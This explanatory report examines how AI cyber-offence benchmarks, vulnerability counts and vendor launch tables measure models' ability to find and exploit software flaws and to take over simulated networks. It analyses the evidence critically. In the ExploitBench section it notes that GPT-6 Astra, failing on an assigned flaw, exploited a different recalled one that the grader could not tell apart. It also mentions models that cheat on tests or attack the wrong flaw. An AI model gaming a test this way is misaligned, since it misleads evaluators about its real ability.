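Suppose a model attempts three flaws, each graded out of 16 points, with one point per capability. It achieves code execution on the first, which earns all 16 points, or 100%. It shows six capabilities on the second, or 37.5%, and none on the third, so its average score is 45.8%. A second model that shows seven capabilities on each of two flaws and eight on the third also earns 22 of the 48 available points and scores 45.8%, even though it can't take over any of the targets and the first model can take over one.

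Mythos Preview's results show the same effect. It scored 69%, but in the May tests it achieved code execution on only 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) raises that count to 21 by combining the runs from two versions of the harness. A risk assessor should ask for the number of flaws that reached each tier as well as the average. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a paper on how to draw out agents' full exploit ability, separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or higher.

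The harness can also raise or lower a model's results. The benchmark's main runs use a plain harness with a limit of 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one command. A second version coaches the agent, for example by telling it to continue when it stops early. Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 20 flaws and code execution on one, at about a fifth of the cost per run. Mythos Preview remained far ahead of both models, achieving code execution on 18 flaws in the plain harness and 16 with coaching.

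Even a full score falls short of a real attack. Code execution in V8 is roughly equivalent to control of one browser tab, according to Cheng and colleagues, but an attacker usually wants control of the whole computer. The agent also knows exactly which version it is attacking. *ExploitBench* warns against treating its scores as real-world success rates for attacks, because it doesn't test whether an exploit works on unfamiliar versions or evades security software.

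### A perfect score on old flaws and 39% on new ones

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, meaning it achieved code execution on each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts. It did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination because all the flaws were public.

In one run that concerned the company, Astra received the description and patch of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and achieved code execution through that one. The grader's random values correctly confirmed that the exploit ran, but they can't show which vulnerability the agent used. *ExploitBench* had presented its lack of a judge as a strength, but ExploitGym uses one to catch this kind of substitution.

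OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, according to its launch announcement.

| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 alone | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What earns credit | Each of 16 capabilities | Arbitrary code execution |
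| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The 61-point drop can't simply be read as the part of Astra's score that came from memory, because several other things changed at the same time. The exploit also had to work in official Chrome releases. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so 100% may be out of reach.

The scoring also appears to differ. The old score takes the best of five attempts, while the new figures are probably averages over repeated attempts. The share of the 20 flaws exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%, and neither 39.0% nor 5.5% is. An average of 39% would mean that Astra succeeded at least once on eight or more of the flaws, possibly many more, so its score on the old measure could be anywhere from 40% upwards.

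OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and says the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. In May, by contrast, failed runs stopped at all stages, and *ExploitBench* concluded that the turn limit was not holding the public models back. A limit that was generous for one generation of models can be too low for the next, which may need more turns because it gets further.

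So nobody can say how much of the drop comes from contamination. Scoring both sets in the same way, on the same kind of target, would give a much better estimate. But the new set does show that Astra can write exploits for flaws it can't have read about in training, and that it is far better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old set, where saturation hid most of the difference, and seven times Sol's on the new one, or more than three times if Sol gets the benefit of the looser limits.

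Astra also discovered and used two zero-days during the tests on the new set. These can't have come from published accounts, but they complicate the score in the same way as the recalled flaw from 2024, because the agent sometimes used a vulnerability other than the assigned one.

Two other tests support the view that the ability extends to unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 CTF-style challenges built on real software, all but one involving a zero-day. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 vulnerable smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, using only attacks reported after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation. Models can therefore score well on new flaws, but much depends on how hard the target is, and a smart contract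 is far smaller than a browser engine.

### Programs without source code

Contamination is less of a worry if the test's makers write the software themselves and keep it private. SRE-Bench does this for reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Attackers need this skill for commercial software, and defenders need it to analyse malware. The agent gets a compiled program, which it can inspect and run, and must meet all six objectives specific to that program to earn any credit.

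Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra left only about two of the 262 tasks unsolved after four attempts, so the test is saturated even though using private software kept the answers out of the training data. The 262 tasks come from only 19 original programs, compiled in different ways and sometimes disguised, so a model that can handle one version of a program may find the others easier.

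Success here proves only that a model understands a program. A model could explain a compiled program perfectly and still be unable to exploit it.

### Whole networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine separate skills. In "The Last Ones", a range built by the AI Security Institute, the agent gets access to a simulated company network and instructions to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. The institute reports how many attempts end in a full takeover. It also reports the average number of steps completed, which measures partial progress much as ExploitBench does.

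In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker using more tokens might have done better. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

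Newer models have done well on other long tests. The security company Irregular ran Astra on CyScenarioBench, which has ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate is the more relevant measure if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

The simulated network in the institute's April tests had no defenders or security software, and actions that would have set off an alarm on a real network had no consequences. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Shorter tests by Irregular suggest that the lack of defenders matters. In those tests, Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100% in simulated network attacks, and 52% in avoiding detection.

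## What counts of bugs found in real software measure

Benchmarks test little of a model's ability to find unknown flaws, so most of the public evidence on that ability consists of companies' announcements of how many vulnerabilities a model found in software such as Firefox or Linux. These counts are more persuasive than benchmark scores because people depend on the software, but they are much harder to interpret. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a model that solves 1,000 has failed 507, but the total number of flaws in Firefox is unknown, so 271 discoveries could be most of them or a small fraction.

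A count also depends on how much the searcher spends. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on a search with one model and gets 100 valid bugs, then spends $60,000 on a search with a newer model and gets 300. The count has tripled, but the yield has fallen from 10 bugs per $1,000 to 5. The lower yield doesn't prove that the newer model is worse, because if both searches covered the same code, the first one removed the easy bugs and left harder ones. To compare the models, the company would have to give both the same budget and the same untouched code.

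The number of bugs found also depends on the choice of software, since a neglected program will usually yield more bugs per dollar than one that experts have audited for decades. It depends on the standard of proof as well, because the same search can be accurately described by its count of crashes or its count of CVEs. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose models helped the researchers find around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel. Just over 20 of the bugs have CVEs so far, and the researchers are still disclosing the rest.

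### The surge of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI looked for the effect in the public record by counting high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The final figures are probably higher, because flaws often take a while to reach the CVE catalogue.

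The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Besides switching models, Mozilla's engineers had built a new harness on top of their existing bug-hunting system, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

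Mythos Preview also costs more, at $125 per million output tokens against up to $25 for Opus 4.6 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If Mozilla had bought the same number of output tokens for both searches, ten times as many bugs would mean only twice as many per dollar. Calculating the actual yield would require knowing how many tokens Mozilla bought for each search.

Epoch AI has the same doubt about the whole surge. Glasswing brought a lot of money and attention to vulnerability hunting along with a new model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. The rise in the CVE count therefore doesn't show how much was due to the new model and how much to the extra effort.

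### What earlier models could already find

The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, had spent months scanning their code with other AI products before anyone ran Mythos Preview on it. Those products had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), describes a Mythos Preview scan in May that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg counts three of the others as false positives and the fourth as an ordinary bug with no security consequences, though Epoch AI describes all four as false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

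Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Others in the industry thought the result reflected curl's robust security more than any weakness in the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Both views rest on the assumption that little was left to find, which now looks doubtful. The October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of which Stenberg (2026) called "rather significant" in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the May scan, and some were found before it, but the scan probably missed many. It was a single run by an outside party on an unknown budget, so it is weak evidence about the model's limits.

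A second argument comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open, the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw. Only one of eight models fully explained a subtler showcased flaw in OpenBSD, and another called the code robust.

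The FreeBSD result is less impressive than it sounds because Fort had already picked one function out of an entire operating system, which is much of the work of a search. Models that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a critic raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Fort acknowledges that these were not full searches, but argues that a well-designed system around a cheap model can narrow the search beforehand and filter out false alarms afterwards. AISLE's record of more than 180 CVEs suggests that this can work. But the experiment only establishes that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws once someone has pointed them to the right place.

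Full searches with older models are better evidence for Epoch AI's view. Bajaj and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their work on the Linux kernel. Using widely available models, the security company Forescout found four zero-days in a network program, including one in code its own analysts had already examined by hand. Outside reports to curl had also improved before Mythos Preview arrived. According to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, fewer than 5% of the 185 reports in 2025 described real security problems. In early 2026, about 10% did, and most of the rest described genuine bugs.

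### Signs of a real gain

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging how serious a flaw is. Fewer false alarms could matter a great deal, because somebody has to check every report. Suppose that, for the search that found 100 valid bugs for $10,000, each check costs $100 of an engineer's time. If half the reports are valid, engineers must check 200 of them, which costs $20,000. If 90% are valid, they must check about 111, which costs about $11,100. The number of bugs and the price of the search are the same in both cases, but the yield rises from 3.3 to 4.7 bugs per $1,000 spent on searching and checking.

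Some evidence for this improvement comes from people who used the model. Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs in its systems, considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The curl scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Epoch AI suggests that skill at writing exploits helps reduce false positives, because demonstrating a flaw leaves less doubt about whether it is real.

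The evidence on severity is less favourable. In May, outside firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings on findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic sends the findings it considers most serious for review first, which helps explain why Claude's figure is so high but not why the maintainers disagreed. Neither comparison includes an earlier model, so Mythos Preview may still rate severity better than its predecessors did. Even so, maintainers would be unwise to plan their work around its ratings.

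A scanner's false-positive rate can depend heavily on whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings or only vulnerabilities do. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. So 91% of the reports identified a real defect, but only 11% identified a defect that curl accepted as a vulnerability. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

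### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, with a ledger of individual findings. The dashboard leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The figures for 2 November 2026 were as follows.

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
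| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings Anthropic sent for checking, with the most serious given priority |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these went out without an independent check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it |

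The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the reviewed findings, which are 17% of the candidates. Anthropic didn't choose those findings at random, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck objects that Anthropic leaves duplicates in its confirmation rate, though the ledger now marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Including them seems reasonable for judging the model's skill, because the model did find real flaws. But VulnCheck is right to object if the rate is used to judge how much safer the software became, since somebody else had already reported those flaws.

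VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls this a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap between this count and Anthropic's 629 to different definitions. VulnCheck counts the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The definition also affects the apparent pace of fixing. Garrity's September article gives the dashboard's total as 421, so it has since risen by 208, while the ledger's "fixed" entries rose by 15.

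The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, but Anthropic hasn't reported most candidates to maintainers, so this percentage doesn't measure how quickly maintainers fix flaws. The 629 patches are 12% of the reported flaws. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). More than half of the reports seem to have gone out since early September, when the ledger showed about 2,300, so maintainers have had little time to deal with them. But even if all 629 patches were for the 2,300 older reports, maintainers would have fixed only 27% of those.

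The main constraint on both reporting flaws and handling the reports is people. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it discloses flaws, and it knows of confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. It now sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent nearly 5,000 by early October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This increases the number of reports and leaves maintainers, many of them volunteers, to check them.

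Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). The company publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding in the ledger. The hash will let others check later that the company didn't alter the details, but it doesn't show that an undisclosed finding is real.

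### The 2026 CVE total and the share attackers use

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). FIRST, an association of security response teams, had expected far fewer. Its median forecast in February was about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). In June it expected about 66,000.

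Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and adding old records. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, only about 0.5% of the year's total, although flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own software may not be credited to Anthropic. If AI explains most of the rise, people probably did much of the searching with models that anyone can use, which fits Epoch AI's view that discovery did not depend on Mythos Preview.

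Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable, according to a VulnCheck estimate cited in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Because the number of published vulnerabilities has doubled, a stable share means that twice as many are exploited. Google's much narrower count has also risen. Its researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025.

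Attackers don't seem to be unusually drawn to flaws found with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, by July. They have exploited two of the 442 credited to Anthropic, where about six would be expected at the general rate. These numbers are small, and some of the flaws are too recent for a fair comparison. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

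### What each reader can infer

Defenders can conclude that searching for flaws with AI is worthwhile, because even curl still had dozens after years of audits and months of AI scanning. They can't use the public counts to decide which model to buy, but they could decide by testing each model on their own code with the same budget and recording how many flaws they confirmed per $1,000, with the hours spent checking included in the cost. The CVE total is also a poor guide to urgency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA abandoned fixed patching deadlines in June and told organisations to begin with flaws that attackers are already using and those on machines exposed to the internet.

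A seller's list of confirmed CVEs is good evidence that its product finds real flaws but poor evidence that the product beats a rival. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares the public records of AISLE and Anthropic. The two are tied at three flaws each in FreeBSD, but AISLE leads five to one in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. Anthropic's one OpenSSL flaw was also among AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier. Maintainers confirmed all of these flaws, but the tallies don't adjust for how much effort each company spent searching. Fort concedes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly it searched OpenSSL.

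A risk assessor can treat confirmed discoveries as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a disappointing scan, such as the one of curl in May, doesn't set an upper bound. The low share of exploited flaws is also weak reassurance, because it reflects what attackers have done with disclosed flaws, not what they would do with a strong model of their own.

The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger show that separate searches often find the same flaw, so an attacker could also find flaws that a defender has found but not yet fixed. The dashboard lists about 4,450 reported findings without a known patch. Some are false alarms and many may be trivial, but an attacker who finds any of the others could exploit them.

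## How companies use the scores to sell coding and security products

Most customers first see a benchmark score in a launch post, where a company announces a new model. The company chooses the tests, the rival models to compare against and the settings. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, included dozens of scores, and the post's coding and security tables show how much those choices matter.

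### The September table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" and lists six coding results.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
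| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |

Astra leads on three tests and trails on three. Its largest lead is on a test that only OpenAI can run, and its 0.3-point lead on DeepSWE is too small to mean much. The results are better evidence that Astra is about as good as its best rivals than that it beats them. Its clearest gains are over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench and 42.7% on the migration tasks. The scores are therefore a stronger reason to upgrade from Sol than to switch from Claude.

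According to the footnotes, each score is the model's best at any reasoning effort, so a customer who chooses a lower effort may get worse results. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says that it didn't tune the instruction for the test and that Codex gives the model a similar one. A Codex customer therefore gets roughly the tested configuration, but a developer who builds directly on the model would have to supply the instruction.

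The security table compares four rival models on five tests, and OpenAI filled in five of the 20 possible rival scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash has none. The two ExploitGym scores in the Claude Fable columns come from Mythos, the restricted version with fewer safeguards. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI disclosed this only in a footnote, and calls such tables "marketing collateral first and comparison tools second".

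Using Mythos is fair if the aim is to compare ability, because OpenAI also switched off Astra's production safeguards for its exploit tests. But neither column shows what an ordinary customer could buy. Fable hands cyber requests to a weaker model, and the launch version of Astra refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. A security team attracted by Astra's 100% on ExploitBench could use the launch version to review and patch code, but not for the exploit work the benchmark measures.

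Coding scores usually carry over to the product better than security scores do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it cited the model's top score on FrontierCode. The company's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards, so most programmers would get the model that earned the score.

### A headline about 27 tasks

Much of the June comparison between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos 5 came from the press. The text of OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% on CyberGym only with the score of OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, and calls it the highest score the company had measured from a single model. Neowin added Mythos 5's 83.8% and announced in its headline that OpenAI had beaten Anthropic.

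The 1.8-point lead equals about 27 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and the test was already close to saturation. OpenAI also reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified defenders with specialised needs and told most others to start with GPT-5.5. A company that read the headline and applied to OpenAI would probably have been directed to GPT-5.5, which scored 81.8%, two points below Mythos 5.

### The products for defenders

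Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models' security skills in products for people who protect software. The main ones are as follows.

| Product | What the customer gets | Who may use it | Evidence the company offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Direct access to Mythos models | At launch, 11 partners such as Apple and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations | Serious flaws found in major operating systems and browsers |
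| Claude Security (Anthropic) | Scans of the customer's code and suggested patches | Claude Enterprise customers | No results from customers in the August announcement |
| Codex Security (OpenAI) | Scans, checks on whether a flaw is real, and patches | Developers, on code they own | More than 30,000 codebases scanned and 500,000 findings fixed |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual screening of cyber requests | Approved individuals and organisations | Skill of the underlying model |
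| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users who do advanced work such as exploit development | Fewer refusals, new flaws found, a customer's testimonial |

Claude Security gives customers the results of a Mythos 5 scan without access to the model. The reason given in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) is that a malicious user who can talk to the model can try to steer it, but one who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has much less to work with. Customers then fix the flaws with whatever model their plan already includes. Anthropic and OpenAI both let security vendors build products on the same principle.

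Anthropic also widened direct access on 6 October, when it expanded its trusted-access scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, into three tiers. Security professionals can apply to any tier, and all three include Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized Access tier.

Google also restricts its strongest security model. Patience reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version with looser cyber restrictions, is available only to vetted defenders. In May, Google launched AI Threat Defense, a platform for detecting and fixing threats, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity stocks plummet following Google AI Threat Defense* (2026).

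The evidence that these products help customers mostly measures activity. Of the findings that OpenAI counts as fixed by Codex Security users, human reviewers marked about 70,000 as fixed, while software classed more than 500,000 as fixed automatically. A finding could disappear because someone repaired the flaw or rewrote that part of the program for another reason. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the findings were serious, or how many the customers' existing scanners would have caught.

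The first five-day sprint of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's work with open-source projects, led to dozens of merged patches. That number is smaller but more convincing, because a merge means that a maintainer wanted the change. Security researchers check the model's findings and patches before any maintainer sees them.

For Daybreak Red, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) leads with a score for how often models complete advanced security requests instead of refusing them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol under Daybreak Blue. Blue makes almost no difference here because Sol itself refuses such requests even when nothing screens them first.

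The gain in skill is less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding zero-days. Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard 300-turn limit and on a second internal test, which grades both discovery and the written report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on that internal test because its reports were sometimes too short. A customer who goes through the vetting for Red is mainly paying for a model that won't refuse. That may be worth a lot to penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, but very little to a team that only reviews code.

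Daniel Alabi, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, made a related point about the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the university's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), he says the model's usefulness in work with many steps, such as proposing a patch, testing it and trying again, "matters more than benchmark gains". That is plausible, but such usefulness is much harder for a buyer to check than a score.

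### The charge that danger is marketing

In April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of what attackers could do with it. It gave access only to selected organisations, which would have to pay once their free credits ran out. Critics suspected a sales pitch. The best-known version of the charge came from Daniel Stenberg, who concluded after the curl scan that the excitement was "primarily marketing".

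Anthropic cited CyberGym as evidence of a "substantial difference" between Mythos Preview, which scored 83.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 66.6%. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, saw the same scores as solid but incremental progress. The share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, so "incremental" slightly understates the gain. But CyberGym only tests whether a model can trigger a crash, and the case for withholding Mythos Preview rested largely on its ability to write exploits.

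In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" and left out how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic did report 89% agreement between the model and human contractors on the severity of 198 flaws, which Schneier and Lie thought was impressive but incomplete. The larger check in May partly supported their criticism, since it found few false alarms but many flaws that the model had rated too high. Despite their criticism, they considered the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness".

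Outside tests challenge Anthropic's claims about discovery more than its claims about exploitation. AISLE's experiments with small models, described earlier, cast doubt on whether only Mythos Preview could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A second group reproduced some of the showcased finds with publicly available models, but according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, both groups left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits.

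Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 at the end of April and found it comparable to Mythos, and that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. This seemed to weaken the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous. But Mythos later scored higher on ExploitBench, averaging 9.90 capabilities out of 16, with occasional nudges, compared with 5.51 for GPT-5.5 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, 2026).

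Anthropic's warning was broadly accurate about exploits, but it was exaggerated if it meant that nobody else's model could find such flaws. We can't tell from the scores why Anthropic gave the warning. A true warning can also be good publicity, and banks and software companies could take from this one that Anthropic had something they might need. In June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with its cyber abilities blocked. That doesn't prove the danger was never serious, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had adequate safeguards.

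### What benchmark makers sell

Several companies that make the tests have products of their own, and some do business with the companies they rank.

Bugcrowd, the security firm that launched ExploitBench with experts at Carnegie Mellon University, also offers environments for training AI models. Its chief executive, Dave Gerry, told Infosecurity Magazine that the company works with "industry model partners" to improve, through these environments, the abilities that the benchmark measures. Poor scores by most models are therefore good advertising for the environments. David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, did warn against extrapolating from Chrome to other kinds of software. Bugcrowd also has less reason to favour any particular model. A more likely problem is that models will train on tasks very similar to those in the test, so that their scores rise faster than their general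 skill.

Cognition makes FrontierCode and also sells the coding agent Devin. In the Astra launch post, a Cognition executive praises the model and says the company is adding it to Devin that day, and a table in the same post reports Astra's FrontierCode scores. These business interests don't seem to have distorted the ranking in an obvious way, since FrontierCode 2.0 places an Anthropic model first and Cognition's own SWE-2 well down the list. But only Cognition can see the tasks, so outsiders have to judge the ranking by whether the results look self-serving.

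Irregular, which ran some of the tests on Astra, works closely with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios. It released its own benchmark for offensive tasks in June. A testing company needs early access to unreleased models, and the developers decide who gets it, which may discourage harsh assessments.

Keeping tasks private prevents contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding broken ones. A good compromise would be to let an unpaid outside group inspect the private tasks and run the models on them. Releasing transcripts would help too, because they show whether a model refused, cheated or attacked the wrong flaw. Transcripts of exploit tests can contain working attacks, so those would have to go only to vetted reviewers.

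Who runs a benchmark matters as much as who wrote it, because a company can produce its own score on an independent benchmark. OpenAI used its own internal implementations of ExploitGym and ExploitBench for its August results, and Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Schneier and Lie want independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funding for academic and civil-society researchers to get access.

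### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

In September the American consulting and defence firm Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks 18 models by their ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The ranking, called the Cyber Weapon Index, averages two scores out of 100. One measures whether the model can find a planted flaw in a small compiled program and a real flaw in a large compiled software library. The other measures how far the model gets through a simulated company network, with and without a stolen password. Each model worked on an attacking machine without a supporting harness.

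| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control of the network |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control of the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Movement between machines |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control of the network |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

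Models with the same average score can differ widely in ability. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both average 38, but Muse Spark was far better at intrusion and sometimes took over the whole network. The last column is also confusing, because Booz Allen says only one model can complete a full attack, but its table credits four with doing so. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, worked out that a model must succeed reliably to get full marks.

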